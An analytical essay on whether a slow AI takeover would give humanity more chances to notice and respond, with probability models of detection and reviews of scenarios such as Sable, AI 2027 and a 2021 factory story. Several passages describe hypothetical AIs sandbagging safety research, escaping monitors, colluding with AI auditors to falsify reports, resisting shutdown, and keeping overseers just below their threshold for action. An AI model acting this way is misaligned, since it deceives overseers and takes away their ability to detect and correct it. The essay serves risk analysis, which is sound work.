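# Whether a Slower AI Takeover Gives Humanity More Chances to Notice and Respond

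## The question and the terms needed to judge it

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain control that humans can no longer take back. Most writers picture a misaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with what its developers and users want. Some describe a takeover that lasts days or weeks, while others describe one that lasts years and looks like business as usual for most of that time. Some conclude that a slower takeover is less dangerous because people would have more time to notice it, but others think people would mostly get used to what was happening.

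Two invented cases show the difference between a fast takeover and a slow one. In the three-week case, an AI copies itself out of its developer's data centre, breaks into two companies that rent out computing power, and empties several corporate accounts to pay for more machines and human helpers. In the third week it locks its opponents out of the networks they would need to switch it off. In the five-year case, the same AI with the same goals gains power without breaking into anything. Companies license it and let it run their purchasing and security. Firms it manages buy data centres. Ministries come to rely on its advice, including on how to regulate AI. By the fifth year it runs the systems anyone would need to shut it down, and when people try, it blocks them.

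Both cases have the same outcome. Which one gives people more usable chances, meaning moments when somebody could notice, understand, act and still succeed?

### What counts as a takeover, and what counts as a sign

Definitions of takeover differ in how final the loss of control has to be. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), a paper on emergency response, adopts the 2026 AI Safety Report's definition of loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". Here, takeover means only the cases where regaining control is impossible. If an AI had spread to thousands of machines but governments could still remove it by shutting down large networks for a month, that would be a loss of control under the Safety Report's definition but not yet a takeover. A takeover also doesn't have to mean extinction.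 *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* allows for permanent outcomes of varying severity, from dystopia to the complete marginalisation of humanity.

The point of no return is the moment after which no human response would restore control. It may come before anyone notices anything. In the five-year case, it might come in year three, for example when the AI's security software reaches the last big data centre. Many visible events would follow over the next two years, but none would give humanity a chance to restore control.

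A sign is an event or trend that an outsider could observe and that results from the AI's pursuit of power. The emptied corporate accounts are signs, and so are the data centres that the AI's firms buy, even though each purchase looks ordinary. A general improvement in AI models is not a sign, since it would happen anyway. A warning shot is a harmful or alarming AI incident, short of catastrophe, that could prompt people to act. Many signs are not warning shots, because they alarm nobody. A warning shot can also come from a different AI that has no plan to take over.

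A takeover is on the fast path if its visible steps take days or weeks, and on the slow path if they take years. An AI that plots in silence for four years and strikes over one weekend is on the fast path, because outsiders have only that weekend to notice and respond.

### Takeoff speed and takeover speed

Much of the older debate is about the speed of takeoff, which is the growth of AI capabilities from about human level to far beyond it. Takeoff can be fast or slow regardless of how quickly a takeover happens.

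"Slow takeoff" has no settled meaning. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, compares two definitions. In the book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines takeoff speed by duration: a fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months to years, and a slow one decades to centuries. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls a takeoff slow if economic output doubles over four years before it first doubles over one year. Even the four-year doubling would be very fast by historical standards. Sarma and colleagues point out that the two measures can diverge if capabilities jump inside a laboratory before anyone deploys them.

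A third usage comes from Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2014), in *Strategic considerations about different speeds of AI takeoff*, a note for the Global Priorities Project. They count even a takeoff lasting months as fast, and one lasting years as slow. A five-year takeoff is therefore slow by their definition but only moderate by Bostrom's, and a reader who applies a conclusion from one to the other can be badly mistaken.

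People also often say "slow" when they mean "smooth". The online essay *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* objects that a smooth takeoff may well take less calendar time than an abrupt one, because developers put steadily improving AI to work on AI research earlier. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) distinguishes fast takeoffs from discontinuous ones (quicker than past trends would have predicted) and concentrated ones (which leave one actor far ahead of the rest). A takeoff can be fast without being either. Below, "fast" and "slow" refer only to calendar time.

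Takeoff and takeover can each be fast or slow, so they can combine in four ways. In the two familiar cases, both are fast or both are slow. An AI might go from human level to far beyond it in one week and seize control the next, in a world much like the present one. Or AI systems might improve over decades while companies and governments hand them one decision after another, until humans have no important decisions left to make. The mixed cases, in which one is fast and the other slow, are less familiar but more instructive.

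A fast takeoff could lead to a slow takeover if the AI needed things that thinking alone cannot supply. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) makes this kind of argument about physical inventions. It argues that high intelligence gives a large advantage only where there are many possible hypotheses and the evidence is noisy, and that even a brilliant agent must then run many experiments, which take time. Chokepoints, steps that hold up everything after them, slow a brilliant agent relatively more than a clumsy one because the brilliant agent wastes so little time elsewhere. Anyone who predicts a quick takeover through new physical technology has to explain how the AI would avoid these delays. The argument is weaker against an AI that needs only existing computers, stolen money and persuasion.

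The reverse combination is a slow takeoff with a fast takeover. In this scenario, AI capabilities grow in full view for twenty years. AI comes to run power grids, freight and weapons, and it behaves well throughout because bad behaviour would get it shut down or retrained. Then it takes control within a few days, which Bostrom calls the treacherous turn. People have only those few days to observe the takeover itself, even though they have been watching AI for two decades.

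So an argument that slow takeoff is safer does not automatically apply to slow takeovers. Most of the classic arguments are about takeoff, and each has to be checked for what it implies about the signs people could notice.

### The exposure argument

The exposure argument holds that more time and more steps give people more chances to discover and stop the AI, and one success may be enough. A hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that something happens, given that it has not happened yet. If discovery has a constant hazard rate h, the chance that an AI stays undiscovered for a time T is e^(−hT), which shrinks towards zero as T grows.

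Bostrom supplied the political side of the argument in 2014. A takeoff over decades leaves time for political processes to adapt. Governments can try one policy, see it fail and try another; a new profession of experts can form; people who are losing out can organise; rival states can negotiate treaties and work out how to enforce them. A moderate takeoff leaves time to use the institutions that already exist but hardly any to build new ones. In a fast takeoff everything depends on what people prepared beforehand, and the game may be lost before anyone sees anything odd. (Bostrom also thought a slow takeoff improbable, so the comfort was limited.)

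Cotton-Barratt and Ord reached a similar view in the same year by asking how much safety work each kind of takeoff would allow. Researchers today don't know what form advanced AI will take, so some of their work will prove irrelevant. In a slow takeoff they could study something close to the real threat, which might make their work several times more valuable. Worry would also spread well beyond specialists, perhaps until public support matched or exceeded that for work on climate change, and the total amount of safety work might grow by a factor of hundreds. Competitors would have time to catch up, and a world with several comparable AI systems is less exposed to betrayal by any single one. These are mostly reasons to expect a better-prepared society, and they provide little evidence about whether anyone would detect a particular AI's betrayal as it happened.

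People still make this argument. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks down what speakers say about AI risk into chains of inference. In one chain, physical and infrastructural limits prevent a fast takeoff, which gives society time to "observe, debate, and respond". In another, developers build advanced AI in stages and can add safeguards at each stage as they learn more.

Jedlička (2026) gives a sociological version in *Why do we need social singularity?*, a critique of scenarios where humanity gradually loses influence as AI takes over work, culture and government. Jedlička argues that these scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. They show a society sliding towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition", whereas real societies argue about new technologies, organise against them and sometimes reverse course. The scenarios are more about gradual drift than about a single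 AI with a plan. If anything, this should strengthen the exposure argument, because people who resist the drift would also obstruct a plan, even if they never suspected one.

### The explaining-away argument

The opposing claim is that people mistake gradual gains for ordinary progress, so the extra chances go unused. Even attentive people could make this mistake. In the five-year case, every sign is public, and some appear in company accounts. But each sign, such as a company buying data centres or a ministry adopting better software, has an innocent explanation that would be correct in nearly every other instance.

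One early statement of this doubt is a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that questions whether slow takeoff is clearly safer. It suggests that as people get used to AI, they come to treat warnings as alarmism, because each year of growing capability without a disaster looks like evidence that the next will be fine. Society also comes to depend on the technology, and the post finds few cases in which people gave up something that useful before the damage was plain. It contrasts this with the fears that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and that the particle collider at CERN might destroy the Earth. In both cases there was one identifiable step, and physicists calculated the danger, whereas a long series of small steps has no single point at which to decide. On balance, the post still favors slow takeoff, provided that institutions are competent enough to use the time.

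Bostrom's book is often cited for the other side, but it also contains a story that fits here. In it, self-driving trucks crash and military drones kill civilians. Investigators blame the machines' poor judgement, engineers improve it, and accidents fall. The public concludes that smarter AI is safer. The argument is strong because this is a fair conclusion from the record. But if a misaligned AI waiting for the right time to act is as likely to produce a long run of good behaviour as an AI with acceptable goals, no amount of good behaviour can show which one we have.

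Both camps can accept that a slow takeover leaves more signs behind, but they disagree about how people would interpret them. Cotton-Barratt and Ord predict a surge of public support because they think people would see the issue as imminent. According to the explaining-away argument, people would not see it that way. On Jedlička's account, people respond more to their interpretation of a situation than to the situation itself. A false rumour can ruin a sound bank, for example, because depositors act on it. By the same mechanism, people who interpret a real threat as progress will treat it as progress.

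### Four conditions and a formula

A sign helps only if four things go right in a row. Somebody has to notice it; call the chance of that v. Those who notice have to read it as a threat (r). Enough people and institutions have to join in a response (c). And the response has to work, which it can do only before the point of no return (e). If each letter stands for the chance that its step succeeds given that the earlier ones did, then a single sign stops the takeover with chance

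s = v × r × c × e

and n independent signs, each with the same s, stop it with chance

1 − (1 − s)^n

since (1 − s)^n is the chance that every one of them fails.

Because the four factors multiply, a sign is nearly useless if any one of them is close to zero. For example, a perfectly visible event is useless if everyone misreads it. When s is small, the expression is roughly n × s, so the slow path is better for humanity if it raises the number of signs by a larger factor than it lowers the value of each.

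The assumption that the signs are "independent" matters a great deal. If there is a chance q that people settle on one harmless story that explains all the signs at once, then the chance of stopping the takeover can't exceed 1 − q, however many signs there are. This is the most damaging form of the explaining-away argument, because it makes five years of evidence closer in value to a single piece of evidence.

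It is hard to say in general how slowness affects v, because investigators have a longer record to examine but less reason to examine it when the trend is gradual. The likely direction is clearer for the other quantities. Slowness may raise n, because an AI that gains power over years has to take more steps, in more places and in front of more people. It may raise c, because coalitions, laws and treaties take months or years to put together. It may lower r, because a gain spread over years is hard to tell from the growth of a successful product. It may also lower e, because the AI has longer to make itself indispensable and to spread to places nobody knows about. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* warns that a system that has copied itself onto an unknown number of computers could be "quite difficult to eradicate".

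## Listing the steps of a takeover that others could see

How many signs a takeover produces, and how likely somebody is to notice each one, depends on what the AI has to do. So anyone judging a scenario should begin by listing its steps, where a step is a change in the world that the AI needs before it can make the next one. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, objects that most accounts of catastrophe are vague about how today's systems would lead to it. Chin does something like this listing for six kinds of risk, drawing each as a chain from a hazard (for example, a model that could help someone make a weapon) through an event to the harm. Chin gives sudden and gradual loss of control separate chains.

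A chain like that explains how the harm comes about. Judging whether anyone would notice also requires knowing who could see each step, how long it lasts, what physical trace it leaves, and whether people could undo it.

In one step of the invented three-week case, the AI copies itself out of its developer's data centre. This takes hours at most, only the developer's security staff could see it, and the only trace is in computer records. People could hardly undo it. In one step of the invented five-year case, a firm that the AI manages buys a data centre. The purchase takes perhaps a year, and the seller, the bank, the power company and the planning office all see it. It leaves a building, which a government could still seize.

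The longer a step takes, the more people have a chance to notice it. Only one shift of watchers can catch a step that lasts one night, while people can inspect a building site for months. The trace a step leaves matters later, when an investigator goes back over what happened. An AI with enough access can alter computer records, but it can't easily alter a building or the memories of the people who built it. A late discovery is more useful if people can still undo the step.

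### Three published scenarios

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) includes a story about Sable, an AI built by a fictional company named Galvanic. The story takes three years to reach its end, when a superintelligence boils the oceans. The time spans in the list come from SuperSummary's study guide to the book. The last column is a judgement.

| Step | Who could see it | How long it lasts | Trace | Could people undo it? |
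|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes how it thinks during a test run, so that monitoring misses it | Galvanic's engineers | 16 hours | Computer records | Yes |
| Copies itself out and gets its own computing power | Galvanic, victims of theft | Not given | Missing money, busy machines | Hardly |
| Replaces a smaller model that Galvanic is about to release | Galvanic | Not given | Altered records | Until the release |
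| Gathers money, human helpers and robots | Thousands of people, each seeing one piece | About five months | Payments, robots in a barn | Mostly |
| Sabotages rival developers | The rivals | Not given | Failed training runs, faulty chips | Partly |
| Causes a pandemic | Everyone | Years, in waves | Mass illness | No |
| Fills dead workers' jobs with robots | Everyone | A year or more | Factories | Only in principle |
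| Redesigns itself and builds molecular machines | Whoever is left | About a week for the first machines | The machines | No |

Outsiders could see six of the eight steps, but only three of those come before the pandemic, and the people who see those three have little reason to tell each other. One has lost money to fraud, another has hired a pleasant remote freelancer, and a rival laboratory has had a training run go wrong. Sable also avoids attention. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a comparison by the makers of a video version, quotes a passage in which Sable could prove the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem when the book appeared, but holds back because the proof would get it noticed.

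In *Why did you have Sable’s expansion phase go that way?*, on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares write that they wanted the Sable story to be "an especially slow and comprehensible scenario". They find it entirely plausible that Galvanic would just tell Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and the story could then jump from the test run straight to the superintelligence. The list would shrink from eight rows to two, and outsiders could see only the last. In *Resources for Part II*, on the same site, they add that the story isn't a prediction, since every extra detail makes a particular path less likely even if many paths end in the same place. That is a good reason to fill in the list for several versions of a scenario and keep the whole range of counts.

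The second scenario comes from *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), which follows a fictional company named OpenBrain month by month. Its system Agent-4 arrives in September 2027 and soon runs as 300,000 copies, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person. Agent-4 deliberately does poor work on the safety research that might expose it. It also controls much of the company's daily operations, handles its cybersecurity, and plans to build a successor that is loyal to Agent-4 rather than to OpenBrain.

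All of that happens in secret inside one company. In January, only the immediate team, OpenBrain's leadership and security staff, a few dozen American officials and some Chinese spies knew what an earlier model could do. The British government's testers have an agreement to see models before deployment, but OpenBrain defines deployment as release to the outside world, so they don't see the models it keeps for itself. Outsiders see none of the steps until October, when a whistleblower passes an internal memo to the *New York Times* and the public first hears of Agent-4. In the ending where the company races on, a robot economy then grows in the open for years before the AIs turn on people.

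Ajeya Cotra described a third path in August 2026, after helping to investigate an attack by a swarm of AI agents on the company Hugging Face. In her account, agents first set up a hidden operation inside the AI company that runs them. They draw newer and more capable models into it and weaken the systems meant to catch them. The company hands over more and more of its work, until the swarm controls both the company's operations and the development of later AI. By then governments and militaries may also depend on these systems, and the swarm can seize hard power, meaning power that rests on physical force. Outsiders could see only the last two of these six stages, and governments coming to depend on the systems would look to them like a series of software contracts.

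In all three scenarios, hardly anyone outside one developer's staff can see the early steps. The steps visible to everyone come late, often after the AI has spread or made itself necessary. The people who matter most at the start are a few hundred employees and anyone they are free to talk to.

These stories are useful for working out who could see each step, but not for estimating how often people would spot one. A story in which an engineer finds the AI out in the second week doesn't end in extinction, so it wouldn't appear in a book about extinction.

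### Slow physical work, and who does it

Jake Steckler, a former Army aviation officer who now studies military AI, thinks such stories skip the hardest part. In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (2026), he considers three ways for an AI to gain hard power. It could take control of existing weapons, build its own, or get armed forces to stand down through threats or persuasion.

Taking control of existing weapons is difficult because few of them are networked. The United States has more than 2 million troops and about 750 bases abroad, and most of its equipment is offline, locked up and operated by people. As a company commander, Steckler was responsible for about $400 million worth of helicopters, drones, vehicles and small arms. He judges that a swarm of AI agents could have disabled almost none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid. Most of today's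 AI-enabled drones still have pilots, and people have to switch them on or load them onto catapults.

So the armed forces would first have to replace much of what they own, and they replace things slowly. Some American cavalry units were still riding horses in the 1940s, about 30 years after machine guns and motor vehicles had made horse cavalry obsolete. The Defense Department used 8-inch floppy disks in its nuclear command system until 2019. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler 2026), a longer study for the Carnegie Endowment, describes eight bottlenecks, with autonomous drones as the test case. Producing such drones in large numbers would require far more factories and substitutes for Chinese components, and those substitutes don't yet exist. Using the drones to full effect would require new doctrine, training and supply chains. A total war against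 an equal opponent would remove most of the political and bureaucratic obstacles, but some of the technical and industrial ones would remain.

Steckler doesn't think any single obstacle is insurmountable, but considers the worst scenarios improbable for two reasons. They require many unlikely events, and clearing the physical bottlenecks takes substantial time, during which the world grows more alert to AI risks. On the list, the steps that clear these bottlenecks take years, leave traces such as factories, and have thousands of witnesses. If every takeover required these steps, any takeover would be very hard to miss.

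But the bottlenecks matter much less if the AI relies on threats, because frightening a president into giving up requires no factory. They also help only if the visible work has to come before the point of no return. Sable never fights an army, and its robot factories go up only after the pandemic, when the survivors badly want them. One contributor to an online discussion, *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, argues that an AI that has taken over a country is most vulnerable to outside attack while it builds its robots, and so would want to build quickly and, at first, invisibly. Sable faces little of this danger because hardly anyone is left who would want to attack.

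Another reply to Steckler is that people may willingly carry out the steps themselves, without an AI having to deceive anyone or hide anything. Steckler reports in the Carnegie study that the White House wants the armed forces to "aggressively adopt" AI, and that the Pentagon has directed the Defense Department to become an "AI-first" fighting force. People also have defensive reasons to adopt AI, which Cotra's blog, Planned Obsolescence, compares to police needing cars to catch criminals in cars. Software developers already need AI to find and patch the flaws that other AI can discover, and auditors may come to need it against fraud that is too fast and subtle for people to follow.

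A sign of a takeover has to result from the AI's pursuit of power. If a defence ministry automates its drones for its own reasons, it shortens the AI's path to power without the AI doing anything. Newspapers could report every contract without revealing anything about the AI's goals. The list therefore needs to show who takes each step, because only steps that the AI takes, or causes others to take, are chances to discover it.

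The reply doesn't refute Steckler's point about time. Ordering an AI-first force is easier than building one, and the Carnegie study finds that current military AI consists mostly of narrow tools that help people process data for intelligence, targeting and logistics. The delay also allows time for a warning shot from some other system. Steckler's argument is good evidence against a military takeover in the next year or two, but much weaker evidence that people would discover one in preparation.

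### The arithmetic of discovery

Suppose that each step of a takeover carries a 5% chance that somebody notices it and finds out that the AI is behind it, and that the steps are independent. If the AI needs three steps, the chance that people discover at least one of them is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. If it needs 40 steps, the chance rises to 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%.

The AI could respond by making each step less conspicuous. Forty steps that each have about a 0.4% chance of being discovered are as risky for it as three steps at 5% each. So the slow path exposes the AI more unless its steps are at least 13 times less likely to be discovered than those on the fast path. That is a demanding condition, but some steps would meet it, such as buying a data centre instead of emptying a corporate account.

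Some chances of discovery arise as time passes and aren't tied to any particular step. An auditor might happen to look at the right account, a human helper might have second thoughts, or a laboratory might invent a better detection tool. Suppose these add up to a 40% chance of discovery each year (a hazard rate h of about 0.51 a year in the formula e^(−hT)). The AI then has a 0.6⁵, or about 8%, chance of staying hidden for five years, and a 92% chance of being discovered in that time.

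That result depends heavily on the rate staying constant. If the AI gets better at hiding and the yearly chance halves each time, the chances run 40%, 20%, 10%, 5% and 2.5%. The AI then stays hidden for all five years with a chance of

0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 ≈ 0.40

and people discover it only 60% of the time. Waiting longer would barely help. Even if the AI's plan went on forever, the chance of discovery would level off at about 61%. Time makes discovery certain only if the yearly chances, added together, grow without limit, and here they never add up to more than 0.8.

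*AI 2027* gives two reasons the rate might fall like that. OpenBrain relies on the older Agent-3 to watch Agent-4, which is much more capable and can make itself look good to its overseer. The people in charge also can't keep up, since even Agent-3 does work in a day that takes them several days to check.

The rate might also rise, because detection tools improve and an AI that recruits more helpers every year has more people who might talk. Steckler expects the world to grow more alert, which amounts to predicting a rising rate. If the yearly chance began at 10% and grew by half each year, people would discover the AI within five years 81% of the time. That is higher than the 60% from a rate that starts four times as high and falls. So in a long scenario, how good the watchers are at the start matters less than whether they improve faster than the AI.

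### When forty steps are worth one

The 87% figure also assumes that the steps are independent. A blind spot that covered every step would cap the chance of discovery, as would a single harmless explanation for all the signs. Suppose that if there is no blind spot, each step has its own independent chance of discovery, set so that the average chance per step is still 5%. The chance of at least one discovery is then as follows.

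| Chance that a shared blind spot exists | With 3 steps | With 40 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 14% | 87% |
| 50% | 14% | 49% |
| 90% | 9% | 10% |
| 95% | 5% | 5% |

The fast path is bad for humanity in every row. The slow path is six times better in the first row but no better in the last. With a 90% chance of a blind spot, 40 steps are worth about as much as two independent ones, and with a 95% chance they are worth exactly one. Testing any single step would give the same 5% in every row, so people who test their safeguards one at a time won't see the danger.

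Blind spots of this kind can come from a shared assumption. If several safeguards all depend on recognising the same kind of reasoning, they can fail together. Galvanic has half a dozen tricks for keeping its AIs from escaping, and all of them had worked on earlier models, according to the book as quoted by AI in Context. Then Sable's thinking drifts into a form that those models never used, and the alarm doesn't go off.

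Failures to notice can also come from having the same watcher in many places. Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, argues that no single hack or illegal order can cause a catastrophe today, because officers and soldiers are expected to use their own judgement in a few extreme situations. If autonomous systems replace those people, control may shrink towards a single point at the top, and one misaligned system could subvert a decisive share of the force. Torges focuses on who can refuse an order, but the same people are also witnesses. If a thousand soldiers find something odd, any of them could report it, whereas a thousand copies of one model may all overlook the same thing. Auditors would have the same weakness if most of them came to rely on the same AI.

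If every investigator works from logs that the AI can alter, a second investigation adds little to the first. If one company decides who may see its models, the regulator, the foreign ally and the journalist all lack the same information. Torges recommends that armies limit how much of the force any one system can reach and avoid a single shared vulnerability. A similar approach to detecting a takeover would be to have some observers who use a different developer's AI or none, and some records that the AI can't alter.

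Dependence between steps can also help the people watching. Each calculation above treats a step as either discovered or missed, but people often half-notice things. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's safety researchers find several anomalies in Agent-4. Adding noise to its workings makes it do better on some alignment tasks, as if it had been using its abilities to sabotage them. Probes of its internal activity suggest that it thinks about deception and takeover when its work gives it no reason to. Any one of these could be an ordinary oddity, but together they alarm the researchers, who write the memo that later reaches the press. The simple formula therefore underestimates the chance of discovery on the slow path wherever somebody collects weak hints in one place. Sable's victims can't make such a connection because none of them has more than one hint.

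Discovery is only the first of the four conditions. If one discovery in four led to a response that worked, the chance of stopping the AI over 40 independent steps would be about 40% instead of 87%. In Agent-4's case, the response to discovery fails. The leaked memo causes a public outcry, Congress issues subpoenas, and one in five Americans names AI as the country's most important problem. Then a committee of company and government representatives meets to decide whether to stop using Agent-4. The evidence is inconclusive and a Chinese competitor is two months behind, so the committee votes 6–4 to continue, and Agent-4 goes back to work more cautiously than before.

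## Judging whether people would take the signs for ordinary progress

Agent-4's overseers had the evidence and still voted to keep it running. So anyone judging a scenario also needs to estimate r, the chance that the people who notice a sign see it as a threat, which can be low even when everyone reasons well.

In the invented five-year case, a firm that the AI manages buys a data centre. Suppose an informed observer initially thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that this AI is working towards a takeover. The purchase should raise that estimate only to the extent that a misaligned AI is more likely than a harmless one to make it. Under Bayes' rule, the observer multiplies the odds of a takeover plan by the ratio of those two probabilities, called the likelihood ratio. If a misaligned AI is 1.1 times as likely to buy the data centre, the chance rises from 0.1% to 0.11%, and the observer is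 right to dismiss such a small increase.

Forty independent signs of the same strength would multiply the odds by 1.1⁴⁰, or about 45, and raise the chance to roughly 4%. For an event this bad, 4% would justify a serious investigation. But an observer who dismisses each sign and goes back to 0.1% before looking at the next will never reach 4%. The signs also may not be independent. Once people know that a firm is growing fast, they expect it to keep buying data centres, so they learn almost nothing new from the fortieth purchase.

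### Good and bad AIs take similar first steps

Human psychology aside, the likelihood ratio may be close to 1 because AIs with different goals may behave alike. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) summarises the idea of instrumental convergence, which is that very different final goals often lead to the same sub-goals, such as acquiring resources and staying switched on. An AI trying to run a hospital network well and an AI trying to take the network for itself will both request more computing power.

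An AI with acceptable goals, however, has reasons to turn down power when gaining it would mean deceiving people or starting a conflict. So how an AI gains power may be better evidence than how much it gains. If the AI's firm buys the data centre under its own name, that is about as likely with acceptable goals as with unacceptable ones (a likelihood ratio near 1). If the firm buys through a chain of shell companies and the AI gives its owners a false reason, that is much more likely with unacceptable goals. A patient AI would know this too, and would buy openly for as long as it could.

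### A society that fixes every fault

An alignment researcher wrote a scenario in 2021 in which people take AI's faults seriously and still lose control. AI systems start running factories, shipping and construction, then design the next factories and AI systems. People soon can't tell a good factory design from a bad one, so they judge by whether shareholders get paid, customers like the products, and cities survive in war games.

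Some early results are bad. An AI financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory's AI colludes with the AI auditors to report excellent but false earnings. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city and corrupt the messages coming out of it to make all seem well. Each time, people respond sensibly, by penalising the AI when a fraud comes to light later, auditing the auditors, and checking the city by satellite. The faults stop, and people give AI more to do. Years later the AI systems disable the sensors, seize the data centres, and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene, and nothing alarming ever appears in the reports.

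Fixing the faults people can see makes AI look safer than it is. Suppose a group of AI systems starts with 100 visible faults and 10 that stay hidden because they also falsify the reports people rely on. Engineers halve the visible faults every year and never find the hidden ones. After four years, recorded faults have fallen from 100 to about 6, a 94% improvement, but all 10 hidden faults remain and now outnumber the visible ones. The public would conclude that smarter AI is safer, as it does in Bostrom's story about self-driving trucks. The real situation could be worse than this example, because an AI that loses reward whenever people discover a fraud may learn to commit frauds that people don't discover.

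Whether patching is dangerous depends on how long the patches keep working. According to a separate 2021 analysis of seven takeover scenarios, there is no takeover if patches keep working however capable AI becomes. If patches never work, failures get steadily worse in public, and people probably stop deploying the systems. The most dangerous case is in between, where patches work well enough to build confidence and then stop working once the AI is capable enough. The same analysis finds that stories about slow takeovers, unlike those about fast ones, have to explain why people keep deploying a dangerous technology for years. A slow scenario that doesn't explain this assumes a low r without arguing for it.

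By the end of the factory story, people also depend on AI to tell them what is going on. In his talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano gives reasons to expect this. AI systems may have seen far more data about their field than any person has, and they think quickly and exist in great numbers. When a company deploys AI today, somebody there often has to understand the field well, but AI may take over that work too. In the story, chief executives can still talk as if they understood their companies, but only because AI assistants brief them. Investigators can choose between AI auditors that always report no problem and more suspicious ones that always report a problem nobody can verify. An auditor that gives the same answer whatever the facts has a likelihood ratio of 1, so its reports are no evidence either way, and hiring more auditors like it doesn't help.

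The scenario's author nevertheless thinks a slower version would be much less frightening, mainly because people would have longer to solve these problems. In the story, the world goes from somewhat strange to unrecognisable in about three years. The author is comparing speeds of takeoff, not of takeover, but still prefers more time even after working out in detail how people could explain the signs away.

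### Real benefits, moving baselines and no clear line

People also accept a step towards a takeover because it benefits them. Driverless taxis show how reasonable this can be. *Will AI Harm Us?* (Skorburg, 2026) describes how Waymo began in suburban Phoenix, with safety drivers, new roads laid out on a grid, and reliable sunshine. The cars were reliable enough there to go on the road, and driving on real roads gave Waymo the data to handle harder places. By June 2026 its cars had covered more than 270 million miles without a human driver and had 82% fewer injury crashes than people driving on the same roads. A city that lets Waymo into another district because of that record is judging the evidence correctly.

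A misaligned AI could follow the same route, proving itself in a small area and asking for a larger one. The benefits of each extension would be immediate, and particular people would receive them, while the cost would be a slightly higher chance of a disaster years away. Anyone who raised the alarm would have to argue for switching off something that works. (Skorburg doesn't expect a takeover soon, since today's AI agents are far less reliable than they are capable, and worries more about people rebuilding their work around AI in order to close that gap.)

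People's idea of what is normal also shifts. In a hypothetical ministry, AI drafts 10% of all decisions in the first year, then 28%, 46%, 64% and 82% in the following years. An official who compares each year with the last always sees an increase of 18 points, and has no more reason to worry in the fifth year than in the second. An official who joined in the fourth year has never known the ministry to work any other way. Only someone who still compares the present with the first year sees that people have stopped making most of the decisions. This mechanism is the easiest to counter, because the ministry only needs to keep an old record and assign someone to check it.

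The lack of a clear line is harder to deal with. People who smell smoke that might be a neighbour's cooking may wait before calling the fire brigade, because a false alarm would be embarrassing. Officials who shut down a profitable AI over a false alarm would face much worse than embarrassment. They might act at 99% confidence but not at 90%, so a misaligned AI would only have to keep them at 90%. It could do that by always having a plausible public reason for its actions and by remaining useful to somebody.

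Setting a limit in advance would help here. If a regulator announces in year one that no AI-managed firm may own more than a certain amount of computing power, crossing that limit is clearly a breach, and people can say so without being certain of the AI's motives. But the AI could stay just below the limit, or argue in year three that the limit is out of date, and by then it might well be right.

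### Harms that people file separately

Kasirzadeh writes mainly about a different kind of slow catastrophe, in which many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse from which it can't recover. She calls this accumulative risk and compares it with greenhouse gases, where each emission seems minor. Her other category, decisive risk, comes from an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligence turning on humanity. In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, Vredenburgh draws on this distinction to argue that accounts of existential risk have considered too few of the ways it could come about.

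Kasirzadeh illustrates accumulative risk with a scenario set in 2040. Criminals break into household devices, and people at first regard the breaches as isolated. Networks of hijacked devices then begin attacking power grids. Meanwhile, fake images and recordings ruin public debate, states and companies watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Kasirzadeh sketches the general pattern as a zigzag, in which society partially recovers at times but becomes more fragile overall. Those recoveries could easily mislead people, because after each one they can fairly say that society coped.

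This scenario isn't a takeover in the sense used here, because no AI in it has to want power and it ends in collapse, not AI control. It still matters for r because it shows how people sort harms. Kasirzadeh observes that most discussion separates existential risks from social ones, such as fraud, surveillance and disinformation, and assumes that the social ones are recoverable. If a misaligned AI steals money and spreads false stories about a regulator, fraud investigators get the theft and disinformation researchers get the stories. Like Sable's victims, each group has only one hint. A misaligned AI's actions would also be harder to notice in a world already full of AI-assisted crime.

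The general idea of losing control by degrees, which Jedlička criticises, is at least becoming better known. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that this could happen even if no AI were seeking power in a coordinated way. In October 2026, CBS News introduced the idea to a general audience in *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop*. People are more likely to recognise a pattern if they have a name for it, although CBS assumed that most of its readers didn't yet have one for this.

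### Seeing the loss of control and accepting it

All of this assumes that people would object if they understood what was happening. In an online discussion of slow takeovers, two participants disagreed about that. One expected AI systems to gain influence openly and for ordinary reasons, much as young people gradually replace the old. The other asked why people wouldn't train rival AIs that didn't take a share, if everyone could see AI systems gaining money and power.

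The first participant answered that people would try to build AIs that don't seek power, but wouldn't insist on perfection. A slightly power-seeking AI may still be well worth using, and most people would give up a little control each year to have its benefits sooner. Later, if AI systems gained legal rights, people might no longer be able to replace them. The critic found this hard to believe, arguing that governments wouldn't accept very powerful agents outside their control, that people would be alarmed by AIs that clearly had their own long-term aims, and that companies would have strong commercial reasons to build AIs that took no power. People could also use mostly aligned AIs to improve the next ones. The first participant agreed that people would be alarmed and would slow AI development, but not that they would do so forever.

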